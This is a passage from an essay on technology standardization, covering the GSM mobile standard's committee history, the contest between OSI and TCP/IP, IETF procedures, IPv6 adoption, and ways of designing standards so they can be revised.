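Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the keyboard, because the evidence that QWERTY is worse is poor. David is right that this doesn't show that markets usually choose well. In Choi's model, users converge too rarely after a trial, which is a reason to expect some failures. Evidence about formal committees is a little more encouraging. *The Link Between Standardization and Economic Growth* (2022), a review, cites work by Rysman and Simcoe suggesting that standards bodies are good at picking important technologies. Rysman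 and Simcoe measured importance by how often later patents cited the ones behind a standard. Citations also rose after a patent owner disclosed its patent to the standards body, so part of that importance may come from being chosen.

A late standard can do harm whichever side of this dispute is right. American railways paid for decades to move freight between trains on lines of different gauges, and they would have paid much the same no matter which gauge was best.

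## GSM: a standard agreed before the market existed

In the early 1980s, European mobile telephony had much the same problem as the American railways. Western Europe had more than half a dozen incompatible radiotelephone systems, so a phone that worked throughout Scandinavia did not work in France. The networks were small, which kept prices high, and most customers were businesses. Ten years later, operators across Europe were opening networks using a single digital standard, GSM. Bender (1999), in *Shaping Technology as a Means of Transforming Society*, calls GSM an anticipatory standard because the participants wrote it during research and development, which largely prevented competition between rival technologies.

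### Choosing a radio design

In June 1982 CEPT, the association of European postal and telephone administrations, set up a study group called Groupe Spécial Mobile, whose initials became the name of the standard. The group had to specify a cellular system for all of Europe in the 900 MHz band. CEPT required from the start that more than one operator be able to run a network in the same country, and that any manufacturer be able to use the standard. The specifications would define what each part of the system did and leave manufacturers to decide how to build it.

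Nobody had decided whether the system would be digital. The fixed telephone network already carried digital speech at 64 kilobits per second, far too much for a mobile radio channel, and engineers hoped to reduce this to 16. Radio signals also bounce off buildings and arrive as several overlapping copies, which disrupts digital transmission more than analogue. According to *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards* (Manninen, 2002), a history based on the group's own papers, the group agreed in June 1984 to aim for a digital system, provided that the cost, sound quality and use of radio spectrum were acceptable. In autumn 1985 it made the test stricter, requiring a digital system to equal analogue on six criteria and be significantly better on at least one.

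Speakers at a cellular radio conference in February 1986 still thought a digital system might carry only twice as many calls as an analogue one and might not be cheaper. That autumn the British delegation listed the main risks, warning that fast enough chips would probably exist by 1990 but might cost too much until late in the decade, and that manufacturers would need a fairly firm specification by the end of 1987 to have their software ready. The group added risk to its criteria and decided to choose the simplest solutions that met its objectives.

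Between October 1986 and early January 1987, the group ran tests in Paris of eight experimental radio systems from competing suppliers. It wanted to choose a method without adopting any one supplier's product. One question was how phones should share the radio band. Frequency division (FDMA) gives each call its own narrow channel, while time division (TDMA) has several calls take rapid turns on a wider one. FDMA failed the cost requirement, and TDMA was better at accommodating new services.

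The other question was how wide a shared channel should be. A Franco-German design called CD900 put 60 calls on a channel 6 MHz wide, while several rivals put about ten calls on a channel of roughly 300 kHz. The band had 25 MHz in each direction, enough for only four CD900 channels. With so few channels, it would have been hard to divide the band between operators, or to introduce GSM gradually beside the analogue networks that already used part of it. The evaluators rated narrow channels better on six of eight criteria and equal on the other two.

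At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, 13 of the 15 administrations preferred narrow channels. France and Germany did not challenge the technical findings, but they had invested heavily in the wide design and held out for it. CEPT's procedure required unanimity, so the group could not make a formal decision. It adopted narrow channels as a working assumption and let the engineers continue their work.

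According to Bender, the final design deliberately combined ideas from several suppliers. Alcatel had just bought CD900's developer, and neither CEPT nor the European Commission wanted one company to dominate. The compromise put eight calls on a 200 kHz channel. It kept all the main suppliers in the project but also made the standard very complex, with about 5,000 pages of specifications.

The group chose its speech coder in a similar way. It began with 26 candidates and tested the best of them in an Italian laboratory. It then took the German coder, which had the best average sound, and added a feature of the French one. The addition cut the bit rate from 14.8 to 13 kilobits per second, well below the original target.

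### Committing the buyers

Manufacturers still had no guarantee that anyone would buy the equipment. On 19 May 1987, ministers from France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom promised commercial service in 1991. On 25 June, the European Community adopted a directive requiring member states to reserve part of the 900 MHz band for GSM by January 1991 and to plan for using the rest as demand grew. On 7 September, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding in which they promised to open service in 1991 and to provide international roaming, so that subscribers to one network could use their phones on the others.

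Manninen thinks the memorandum required little in practice, since many of its other aims were vague or unrealistic. But participants thought it was essential because it gave manufacturers enough confidence to invest. By one estimate, at least ten manufacturers together spent 300 million ECU (the Community's currency unit) and 5,000 person-years preparing to bid.

The operators missed their opening date of 1 July 1991. The first phase of the standard had passed its approval procedure only in May, the one accredited supplier of test equipment was late, and a phone approved in one country was not necessarily approved in another. Two private operators, Radiolinja in Finland and Vodafone in the United Kingdom, opened networks in December 1991, but there were no approved phones until June 1992. By then the operators had agreed to let manufacturers do some of the approval tests.

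The amount of demand remained a guess. Manninen compares a 1988 forecast, made for the European Community, with what happened in western Europe:

| Year | Forecast subscribers (millions) | Actual subscribers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 1993 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| 1994 | 2.62 | 4.24 |
| 1995 | 4.08 | 10.23 |
| 1997 | 7.67 | 45.00 |

The forecasters expected about 15 million subscribers in 15 countries in 2000, and the actual figure was 237 million. The error did little harm because GSM could expand. In 1990, after British operators asked for a system with more capacity and cheaper handsets, the group extended GSM to a second band around 1800 MHz. If the forecast had been too high by the same factor, manufacturers would have lost most of their investment.

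### How anticipatory was it?

In Sherif's terms, the digital radio link was anticipatory, since nobody was selling a digital cellular service when the group chose it. But the group already knew that people wanted to make mobile calls. The Nordic countries had opened their analogue network, NMT, in 1981, and by October 1989 Europe had 2.2 million analogue subscribers. Iversen (2001), in *Patenting and Voluntary Standards*, describes GSM as combining pre-market and post-market standardization. Time division was already a known technique with military origins, although nobody had used it on a large commercial scale. Some critics in the early 1990s dismissed GSM as old technology.

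The Nordic countries had defined open interfaces between phones and networks and bought equipment from several manufacturers. Funk, in *The Co-Evolution of Technology and Methods of Standard Setting*, credits Nordic agencies and companies with persuading Germany, France and others to do the same. VINNOVA, the Swedish innovation agency, traces part of Ericsson's later success to the technology and market position it had built under NMT.

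Other parts of GSM fit the participatory class. In 1990 the group froze a first phase of the specifications and left extra services for a second phase, which it finished after networks had opened.

The Paris tests also avoided the main drawback of a trial in Choi's model, the temporary loss of compatibility. The GSM group learned from prototypes, so no subscriber bought a phone that followed a losing design. The tests were a good way to find out whether a radio design worked, but they could not show how many people would buy a phone.

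### The American alternative

In the analogue era, the United States had a single standard, AMPS, which the FCC approved in the early 1980s, while Europe had incompatible networks. According to Funk, more than 80 per cent of the world's mobile subscribers at the end of 1986 used NMT, AMPS or an AMPS variant.

In 1994 the FCC allocated 120 MHz of spectrum for new digital services and let operators choose their technology. They used four:

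- GSM
- TDMA, an American standard named after the time-division method that GSM also uses
- CDMA, or code division, in which many calls share the same frequencies at once and the receiver picks out one by its code
- iDEN, a Motorola system that combined a phone with two-way radio

Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, argue that compatibility matters less in wireless telephony than in most industries with network effects, because subscribers to different networks can call each other as long as the networks are connected. A common standard can still make equipment cheaper through larger production runs, and it can improve coverage. But they found that CDMA, TDMA and GSM had each reached nearly equivalent nationwide coverage in the United States, although the FCC had not mandated a standard or nationwide roaming. CDMA networks also offered more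 and better data services than GSM networks.

In Choi's notation, connecting the networks reduces Δ, so less is lost by experimenting. The reduction was probably smaller in Europe, because Europeans who crossed a border usually left their operator's territory, while a single company could cover the whole United States with one technology, as Sprint did.

The same three economists tested the effect on growth in an earlier, unfinished draft, *Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2001). They used yearly data from 25 developed countries for 1994 to 1999 to compare countries that had one digital standard with countries that had several. After allowing for price, population, income and other factors, they found that countries with several standards had, if anything, more subscribers, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.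 They thought Europe had probably led at first because it started sooner. They called these results preliminary, and the 2003 article omits the test and leaves the question open.

This comparison may understate the benefit of a single standard, because agreeing on one may be part of the reason Europe started earlier. Europe had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993, while the FCC's first auction of the new licences did not finish until March 1995. But the United States had other reasons to be slow. *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) attributes the delay to the country's cheap and robust wired telephone network. Americans also had a single analogue standard already, so they had less to gain from replacing it.

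### Why GSM spread

Governments can affect both how many users a technology has and how many people expect it to have. Funk and Methe (2001), in *Market- and committee-based mechanisms in the creation and diffusion*, argue that when a large country or region chooses a single standard, the standard's forecast number of users rises at once, which leads other countries to adopt it. The dates support this. Australia's telecommunications regulator recommended GSM in May 1990, more than a year before any network was due to open, so it must have relied on expected users. By 1997 GSM had about 66 million subscribers, roughly a third of the world's mobile users, and a quarter of GSM subscribers were outside Europe. Funk (2002), in *Market and Committee Mechanisms in Setting Global Standards*, concludes that committees mostly chose the mobile standards, and increasing returns to scale in the market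 then made some of them global.

Pelkmans (2001), in *The GSM standard*, gives the central role to governance, contrasting the coordination among public and private bodies at several levels with the non-cooperative American process. The commitments of 1987 are good evidence for this view, but people disagree about who deserves the credit. *International cooperation and the logic of networks* emphasises the European Commission's leadership. However, CEPT did the technical work until ETSI took over in 1989, and CEPT turned down the Commission's offer to pay for the group's secretariat and house it in Brussels. The Community's most important contribution was probably the spectrum directive, because CEPT had no power to make governments clear a radio band.

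Good coordination can't fully explain GSM's success, since the Community's plan for high-definition television also had directives behind it and failed. Meyer (2012), in *Public intervention in private rule-making*, studied the Commission's interventions in both industries and found that private standard-setters often struggle without public help. This finding fits GSM, but it doesn't explain why GSM succeeded and the television plan failed.

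Part of the difference was that Germany badly needed a new network, because its analogue system was short of capacity and mobile phones were expensive there. In 1992 Germany had 90 per cent of Europe's GSM subscribers. Where analogue networks worked well, they kept growing. TACS, a variant of AMPS, still had more European subscribers than GSM in August 1995, and GSM did not overtake all the analogue systems combined until the summer of 1996. Italy, Spain and Austria had opened new analogue networks in 1990, and they were among the last in western Europe to offer GSM. If the group had finished a few years later, more countries would probably have opened new analogue networks first and adopted GSM late.

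New operators also helped GSM, which arrived as governments were ending telephone monopolies. The *GSM Case Study* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, links GSM's momentum to this liberalization. Most of the new private companies had no analogue network to protect, so they had reason to start early. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, found that countries' rates of mobile phone use converged slowly, partly because some regulators were late to issue the first licences. Competition and the common standard arrived in Europe at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

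Patents explain who profited from GSM better than they explain why it spread. The group would only consider speech coders from companies that promised free licences within the CEPT countries. Operators later tried to impose similar terms on all equipment suppliers, but Motorola refused. It claimed to hold between two dozen and 30 essential patents, which nobody could build GSM equipment without using. This was three times as many as its nearest rival. From 1991 it exchanged licences with Alcatel, Siemens, Ericsson and Nokia. By then, Motorola and a few consortia had won almost all the contracts for network equipment. Holding patents gave these suppliers a reason to promote the standard, but making outsiders pay royalties could also have slowed its spread. Iversen concludes that royalties in the European Union never became prohibitively high.

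### The technology Europe left out

GSM kept CDMA out of Europe's second-generation networks. The group had included a form of code division among the methods it agreed to study in 1984, but British research on such techniques reached a dead end. The American company Qualcomm proposed its version of CDMA to the American industry in 1989, two years after the Madeira meeting. The choice of time division was not premature, because nobody in 1987 had good evidence that code division would be better for a system due to open in 1991. The drawback came in the 1990s, when operators elsewhere could try CDMA with paying customers while European operators had to keep to GSM.

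Both main third-generation standards used coding schemes derived from second-generation CDMA. CDMA2000 was a fairly simple upgrade for existing CDMA networks, while WCDMA, which Europe chose, was incompatible with GSM. According to Gandal and colleagues, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers at the end of January 2003 and WCDMA had 160,000. Competition in other countries had produced practical knowledge about code division that Europe had not developed itself. This is consistent with Cabral and Salant's argument that a common standard weakens the incentive to improve a technology.

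The 2003 figures exaggerate Europe's disadvantage, though. CDMA2000 had a head start because it could run on upgraded networks that already had customers. WCDMA later became the more widely used of the two, and fourth-generation networks replaced code division with another method. Europe lost several years of experience with CDMA but was not permanently stuck with a worse technology.

### When the GSM approach can be repeated

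The European Community tried a similar approach with the third generation and did worse. ETSI approved WCDMA well before the equipment was available, and the Community required operators to offer service by the end of 2002, but none met the deadline with WCDMA. ETSI also weighted its members' votes by their European turnover. Qualcomm, which knew the most about CDMA, had no significant revenue in Europe and so had little influence over the decision.

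GSM is a useful precedent for other early standards if the following conditions hold:

- **An earlier product has shown that people want the service.** NMT and the other analogue networks did this for GSM. Third-generation operators were selling fast mobile data, for which there was much less evidence of demand.
- **Engineers can compare working prototypes.** The GSM group also agreed on most of its criteria before the tests, which made the results harder to dispute.
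- **A few large buyers can commit themselves in advance.** In 1987 a single meeting of telephone operators could represent most of the western European market. Television viewers could make no such promise about high-definition sets.
- **Everyone needs something that the government controls.** A mobile operator can't do without spectrum, whereas Sky found a way around the European television rules.
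- **The specification leaves room for improvement.** GSM's authors let operators and manufacturers decide exactly when a network should pass a moving caller from one radio cell to the next, because the best method depended on the size and layout of the cells.
- **Other people remain free to try what the standard excludes.** Europe could adopt code division later because operators outside Europe had already used it.

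The last condition conflicts with how GSM spread. Each country that adopted GSM because it expected others to do the same made the standard more valuable to its users, but left one fewer place where an operator might have tried CDMA.

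## OSI and TCP/IP: two ways of standardizing the early internet

While European telephone administrations were working on GSM, they were also helping to write Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an international standard for connecting computers. Governments in Europe, North America and Asia supported it, and by the mid-1980s most people in the industry expected the world to adopt it. Instead, the world's computers ended up using TCP/IP, which came from a research network funded by the US military.

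TCP/IP, like OSI, was an anticipatory standard. Its designers published the first version in 1974, years before anyone sold a product that used it. The comparison therefore doesn't support the usual lesson that a committee should wait for working technology and then write it down. The two projects differed in how they got from a first design to their first users.

### What the protocols were for

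A protocol is a set of rules that two machines follow when they exchange data. In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers usually followed different rules, and so did the networks that linked them. The designers of both OSI and TCP/IP wanted any computer to be able to send data to any other, regardless of manufacturer or network.

OSI and TCP/IP both use packet switching, in which a computer breaks a message into small packets and the receiving computer puts them back together. In TCP/IP, the Internet Protocol (IP) puts the destination address on each packet. Machines called gateways, which join one network to the next, read the address and pass the packet on. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs only on the two computers at the ends, where it puts the packets in order and has the sender resend any that went missing.

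David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, led the technical work on TCP/IP from the early 1980s. In Pelkey's *Interview of Dave Clark* (2010), recorded in March 1988, he explains that the designers put anything gateways could look at into IP and everything else into TCP or the applications.

OSI was broader in scope than TCP/IP. Its reference model divided communication into seven layers, from cables at layer 1, through transport at layer 4 (roughly what TCP does), to applications such as email at layer 7. Committees would then write protocols for each layer. OSI's British proposers wanted an alternative to the closed systems of companies such as IBM. General Motors, which had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers using largely incompatible equipment, was a leading supporter.

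### Two projects with the same origin

Andrew Russell, a historian of technology, tells both stories in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013). Researchers from the United States, Britain and France formed a working group on packet switching in 1972, with Vint Cerf as its first chairman. In 1975 the group submitted a protocol to CCITT, the international body for telecommunications standards, whose engineers rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned and went to work with Robert Kahn at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where they could develop TCP/IP with a small community of contractors. Many of the working group's other members joined OSI.

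| Year | OSI | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | | Cerf and Kahn publish their design |
| 1977 | ISO sets up the OSI committee | |
| 1980 | | The US Defense Department publishes TCP and IP as standards |
| 1983 | | The ARPANET, DARPA's research network, switches to TCP/IP on 1 January |
| 1984 | ISO publishes the reference model | |
| 1985 | The US National Research Council recommends that the Defense Department move to OSI | |
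| 1988 | The US Commerce Department orders federal agencies to buy OSI products | |
| 1992 | | The US government opens the internet's main backbone to commercial traffic |
| 1995 | The US government drops the buying requirement | The IETF publishes the first version of IPv6 |

DARPA forced the 1983 switch to TCP/IP by ending support for the ARPANET's older protocol, so contractors who wanted to stay connected had to change. Clark recalled that "we had to legislate it", and that people accepted the reasons but wished they could do it some other year. Most applications were easy to move, but email caused more trouble because the engineers had chosen to redesign it at the same time.

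The 1988 order applied to computers that agencies bought after August 1990. By then the Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, had officially accepted that it should move to OSI. Outside the United States, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government actively opposed the internet because it saw TCP/IP as a non-standard American technology. In December 1991 the IETF's *Towards the Future Internet Architecture* recorded the view of some internet engineers that the community should let TCP/IP "strangle in its success" and switch to OSI.

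The OSI project had nearly stalled by then. In 1995 the US government revised its rule to let agencies buy other protocols, including TCP/IP, which most of them were already using.

### Clark's two elephants

The best-known explanation for OSI's defeat is bad timing. Clark called his version "the apocalypse of the two elephants", because activity around a new subject comes in two humps that look like elephants on a graph. First there is a burst of research, and later companies invest billions. A committee should write its standard in the trough between the humps. If it writes earlier, nobody understands the subject well enough and the standard will be bad. If it writes later, firms have already invested in different designs and will ignore the standard. If the humps are close together, the committee has too little time to write it.

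Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks* made this argument famous and applied it to OSI. By the time the OSI protocols appeared, research universities were using TCP/IP widely and vendors had cautiously begun to sell it. Vendors didn't want to support a second set of protocols until they had to, so each waited for another to go first, the same penguin effect seen with offices.

The facts fit the explanation that vendors waited for one another to adopt OSI better than they fit Clark's two elephants. Tanenbaum accepts that the billion-dollar wave of investment had not yet arrived when OSI appeared, so the committee was still in time by Clark's test and was late only because TCP/IP already had users.

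The trough is also hard to find. According to Russell's figures, American revenues from computer communications rose from about $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988. Yet in 1992 engineers were still struggling with limits on routing and addressing that the designers of TCP/IP had not foreseen. The research was unfinished when the money came, which suggests that the humps overlapped.

TCP/IP itself doesn't fit Clark's argument well. Cerf and Kahn published their design in the middle of the research hump, which by that argument was too early to set a good standard. Clark was partly right, since addressing became a serious problem, but the design was good enough to spread.

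OSI was early in some layers and late in others. Its main transport protocol came from a 1976 design that three European research networks adopted immediately, according to *How in the Heck do you lose a layer*. But early versions of the reference model did not fit the protocols computers were already using to communicate, as Cisco's *The Elements of Networking Style* points out. Two of the seven layers, session and presentation, had no counterpart in TCP/IP, and Clark said in 1988 that he still saw no sense in them.

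The lesson was not obvious at the time either. The 1989 edition of Tanenbaum's book favoured OSI so heavily that Yee (1994) complained about it in a review. Clark told Pelkey in 1988 that his board was pushing TCP/IP forward until the ISO standards displaced it, "which may or may not ever happen". Others saw the problem sooner. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

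### Complexity

OSI's engineers could not agree on how packets should travel. Computer specialists wanted to send each packet independently, while telephone engineers wanted "virtual circuits", which first set up a connection, as a phone call does. The committees included both as options, which made the standards longer and meant that two products could comply with OSI and still be unable to communicate. The American purchasing rule therefore had to list the options agencies should ask for.

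The more common complaint, that OSI had too many layers, is weaker. *OSI – a critique*, a set of notes from Cambridge's computer laboratory, argues that software for OSI's transport and packet protocols could be almost exactly as efficient as TCP/IP, and that some of it was.

People also complained to Clark that TCP/IP was too complicated ever to run on a small computer, so he wrote a version in three and a half pages of code. He managed this mainly by writing it for a single application, remote login. He estimated that supporting many different applications accounted for as much as nine tenths of the complexity. In another protocol he examined, only 6 of the 66 pages of code dealt with the protocol itself. The amount of code in a product is therefore poor evidence of how complicated the underlying standard is.

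Xerox's XNS protocols, a simpler rival, also lost to TCP/IP. They had a reputation as TCP without the needless parts, and for a while about as many West Coast vendors used XNS as TCP/IP. Clark blamed the failure of XNS partly on Xerox, which published the lower layers but never released a specification for remote login or mail, and kept its printing protocol secret. Complexity probably hurt OSI more by delaying its products than by putting users off them.

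### Committee politics

In 1978, Charles Bachman, the first chairman of the OSI committee, questioned how anyone could get ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten countries to agree in the foreseeable future. Every proposal had to pass through four stages, and hundreds of engineers attended the meetings. Even the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply" caused complaints. John Day, an American delegate, remembered IBM's representatives skilfully steering disputes to suit IBM, which sold a competing network design.

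Russell concludes that OSI failed because of its openness, since the rules let any interested party join, including firms that gained from delay. Day disagreed in a mailing-list discussion of Russell's article, writing that all consensus processes have these properties. Crocker (2013), who had helped to manage the IETF in the early 1990s, replied that the IETF had not often shown them. Simcoe's finding that the IETF slowed down as commercial participants arrived partly supports both men.

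TCP/IP's early managers also avoided the problem by keeping people out. Clark told Pelkey that their working group began with about 20 people and that one meeting in 1983 or 1984 drew 95. The managers then formed a smaller board and gave it an obscure name, hoping nobody would want to come. They later abolished that board and created another.

DARPA could also head off rival designs. In 1976 Clark's colleague David Reed proposed a simpler alternative to TCP. DARPA's managers liked it but asked the MIT group to join the TCP project and bring their ideas, and part of Reed's design ended up in TCP. ISO had no way to do this, because no single organization funded all of its delegates.

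Russell's 2014 book chapter on this period is titled *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, a mailing-list post from April 2026, objects that central funding doesn't necessarily mean central decisions. In Reed's case, DARPA persuaded rather than ordered, though people probably agree more easily with whoever is paying them.

### Paper copies and free code

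ISO sold paper copies of its standards, while anyone with a network connection could read the internet's standards for free. This can't have mattered much to IBM, because writing the software cost far more than buying the documents, but it would have mattered more to students and small firms. Xerox's case suggests that a missing specification does more damage than an expensive one.

Free software was more important than free documents. DARPA paid people to write TCP/IP for many operating systems, including the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. The version for personal computers came about almost by accident. Around 1983, Clark's group adapted his small program to the PC and began mailing floppy disks to anyone who asked. They tried to license it to the network company 3Com, which wanted exclusive rights, and eventually gave it away on condition that nobody removed the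 copyright notice. After about a year, three or four companies were selling it with technical support. John Romkey, who had done much of the work as a student, then founded a company that sold thousands of copies.

A computer manager in the late 1980s could therefore install TCP/IP straight away or wait for OSI products that might be better. As in the earlier example of a ready standard and a slow one, a few years of delay can cancel out a considerable advantage in quality. Chiappa (2013), who worked on the early internet, thought Russell's article paid too little attention to TCP/IP's head start, which he called "really a Big Deal" because of the network effect.

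TCP/IP's head start seems the strongest explanation, because it accounts for why OSI failed even where governments had required it. Politics and complexity help explain why OSI was slow enough for that head start to matter.

An installed base alone does not determine which protocol wins, though. In 1983 most machines in Clark's building ran CHAOS, a protocol invented at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and TCP/IP displaced it after a long argument between the laboratories. DARPA removed the ARPANET's old protocol by order. Both networks were small, and one organisation controlled access to the ARPANET.

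The 1988 purchasing order gave the US government much less control, because an agency could buy a computer with OSI software and keep using TCP/IP on it. The operators who signed the GSM memorandum had promised to run a service as well as buy equipment.

Public money therefore helped both sides. It paid for TCP/IP's research and software and for the first users required to adopt it, while OSI had the support of official recommendations and purchasing rules. The commercial market took over later. *Scaffolding the New Web*, a 2000 study by Libicki, Schneider and colleagues for the White House science office, credits the web with making the internet prominent. The web's standards came from outside the IETF, and by then TCP/IP was the obvious network to build the web on.

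### Rough consensus and running code

By 1992 the internet was running short of addresses and its routing was under strain. The board that oversaw the IETF recommended that engineers consider an OSI protocol, CLNP, as a replacement for IP. At a meeting that July in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hundreds of engineers protested, and they later removed the leaders responsible.

Russell describes this as prejudice against OSI. Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterization. In his account, CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning a comparison with several other designs, and the board caused the revolt by choosing it before the comparison was finished. If he is right, the engineers objected mainly to a premature decision.

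In his slides for the meeting, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992), Clark rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code", which became the IETF's motto. *Making Standards the IETF Way* (Crocker, 1993) describes the five-step procedure behind the motto.

1. The steering group sets up a working group with written goals and a schedule. Anyone can join by email, and there is no formal membership.
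2. The working group drafts a specification. Nobody votes, since there are no members to count. The group needs "rough" consensus, so a few people who still disagree can't block it.
3. The steering group asks for public comments and, if satisfied, publishes the document as a Proposed Standard. The specification must be stable and have no known gaps. Working software is encouraged but usually not compulsory.
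4. After at least six months, the document can become a Draft Standard if at least two independent implementations have worked together and tested every function.
5. After at least four more months and significant use in the field, it can become a full Internet Standard.

The fourth step tests the document as well as the software. If two teams build from the same text and their programs can't communicate, either the text is ambiguous or somebody has misread it. The test is weaker if the teams talk to each other, and Crocker says implementers often passed on informally what the documents left out. The rules were also a little less strict than the motto, because a specification could reach the first official level without any running code.

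The IETF set out the three levels in October 1996 in RFC 2026, part of its "request for comments" document series. When it reduced the levels to two in 2011, in RFC 6410, it said that the vast majority of specifications never got past Proposed Standard and that very few had advanced in the previous ten years. The change merged the top two levels and dropped the waiting period between them. To advance, a specification still needed two independent, interoperating implementations, which now had to be in widespread use.

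The document numbers give a rough idea of how rare the top level is. In June 2022 HTTP/1.1, one of the main protocols of the web, became Internet Standard number 99, while its number in the RFC series was 9,112. The comparison is crude, because the RFC series also includes advice and experiments, and one standard number can cover several documents.

The lack of promotions seems to have done little damage. The rules required regular reviews of specifications that stayed at the first level, but an early draft of the IETF's 2011 change acknowledged that these reviews had not happened and nobody had noticed any ill effects. Engineers built products from Proposed Standards, found the faults by using them, and had little reason to do the paperwork for a higher label. The IETF later acknowledged that its review of Proposed Standards had changed so much that the 1996 description of them was out of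 date.

More changes may follow. *The Internet Standards Process*, a February 2026 draft by Salz and Bradner (2026), would replace RFC 2026. *Process Document Anachronisms* (IETF, 2026), a draft from the same month, raises the question of what harm would come from having only one level.

It is hard to say how much of the internet's success came from this procedure. Agre (1998) summarises work by William Lehr, who attributed part of the IETF's success to favourable early conditions. Lehr thought other bodies could still copy the IETF's insistence on working models and its habit of standardizing only part of a system.

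### IPv6

The IETF's next attempt to replace IP is a useful test, because this time the IETF was trying to displace its own installed base. Version 4 of IP, which the internet has used since 1983, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, and engineers could see in the early 1990s that this would not be enough. In December 1995 the IETF published the first specification of version 6, whose addresses are four times as long, so running out is no longer a practical concern. The world's central pool of unused version 4 addresses ran out in February 2011, so the replacement was ready 15 years early.

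In 2013 IPv6 carried only about 1 per cent of internet traffic, according to Russell. Google instead measures the share of its users who connect over IPv6, which was just under half in 2025, thirty years after the first specification. That share varies widely between countries, and was well above half in France, Germany and India.

The main reason is that the two versions are incompatible, unlike many editions of Ethernet. A computer with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. A company that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep IPv4 running too, or use a translator, until nearly everyone else has moved. It pays for the new system right away but saves nothing on the old one for years.

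Engineers also found an easier way to deal with the address shortage: network address translation, which lets all the devices in a home or office share one public address. It complicates some applications, but each network can install it without waiting for others.

In 1983 DARPA could set a deadline for a few hundred computers and disconnect any that missed it. By 1993 Crocker estimated that the internet had 50,000 networks and 30 million users, and nobody had the authority to set a deadline for them. Clark's 1992 slides had listed "setting long-term direction" among the things the IETF was bad at. The IETF did set a direction in this case, but it could not make people follow it.

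The change to IPv6 was easier for networks with no old equipment to protect. Jio, an Indian mobile operator that opened in 2016, relied on IPv6 from the start, and its growth helped make India one of the leading countries in IPv6 adoption. Jio needed hundreds of millions of addresses, which it could not have obtained under IPv4, so it benefited from a standard that most established networks had ignored for twenty years. IPv6 became a full Internet Standard only in July 2017.

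## Standards built to be revised

A committee worried about standardizing too early or too late can publish early and leave room to change the standard later. It can also standardize a technology in stages. *Mediating and catalysing innovation*, by Featherston, Ho and Brévignon-Dodin, offers a framework for planning the order. Planners chart the steps by which a technology will develop and the knowledge that people must pass on at each step, then ask which standards would help. The framework's test cases were synthetic biology, 3D printing and smart electricity grids. Standardizing in stages often means agreeing early on terms and measurements, which seldom commit anyone to a design, and setting standards for the product itself later.

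### Provisional documents

ISO has two kinds of document for unsettled subjects. A Technical Specification covers work that is still developing, or on which members can't yet agree. A Publicly Available Specification lasts at most six years, after which ISO must convert it to another kind of document or withdraw it. Both give engineers a text to build from while leaving the committee free to rewrite it. But manufacturers have less reason to invest in a design that may change.

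A provisional document becomes hard to change once enough people rely on it. Companies built the internet on documents at the IETF's lowest maturity level, for example. In June 2007 the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, began certifying products built to a draft of the fast Wi-Fi standard 802.11n. IEEE did not approve the final version until September 2009, and by then so many people owned equipment built to the draft that its committee had little freedom to break compatibility.

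Frequent revision can also leave users worse off. Suppose 100 people use one version of a program, and the network benefit is again the square root of the number of users, so each gets 10. A new, incompatible version is worth 2 more and costs 1 to install. If everyone upgrades together, each gains 1. If only half do, the network benefit falls to about 7. Until the rest follow, the upgraders are about 2 worse off and the others about 3. For this reason Egyedi, in *The Impact of Competing Committee Standards*, counts successive versions of a standard as competitors, much like rival standards. A new version that works with the old one, as in Ethernet, avoids most of the loss.

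### Requirements on results

A performance requirement can outlast several designs. A rule on a car's stopping distance applied to both drum brakes and the disc brakes that largely replaced them, whereas a rule describing a drum brake would have needed rewriting. But manufacturers have to prove by testing that they meet a performance requirement, instead of just following a prescribed design.

A performance requirement fails when the test doesn't measure what people care about. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the American laboratory test for nitrogen oxides because their software detected the test and turned up the emission controls. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. The limit was reasonable, but the test no longer showed whether the cars met it. With a young technology, the committee may have no valid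 test to begin with, and whether valid tests exist for AI safety is still an open question.

### Stable layers

Hanseth, Monteiro and Hatling (1996), in *Developing Information Infrastructure*, argue that standardization is a precondition for flexibility. Engineers divide a large network into modules to make it manageable. The standard fixes what each module does for its neighbours but not how it does it. Anyone can then rebuild the inside of a module without disturbing the rest, as long as the connections between modules stay the same. Email, for instance, can run over a new kind of cable because the layers in between handle the details of the cable.

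Smaller modules are also easier to change. Web browsers skip any part of a page they don't recognize, or show it as plain text, so designers can add features without breaking old browsers.

Designers have to draw the boundaries between parts of a standard before they know which parts will need to change. OSI's email standard combined a person's identity with the means of locating that person, so an organisation that changed its network provider had to change the address of everyone who worked there. OSI divided the whole system neatly into layers, but Hanseth and colleagues thought its designers had packed each protocol with so many features that it was almost impossible to implement and even harder to change.

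Layering also does not help when the shared layer itself has to change. Engineers developed and tested four versions of IP between 1974 and 1978, then barely changed it for about fifteen years while new applications multiplied above it. This stability made IP much harder to change, even as it made everything else easier to change. When the IETF planned the next version, it found that at least 27 of its 51 full standards would need revision, along with at least 31 of the 150 that had not yet become full standards.

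The internet kept growing on IPv4, the old version of its protocol, largely because of network address translation. Hanseth and colleagues had expected the internet to collapse if it could not change.

### Converters

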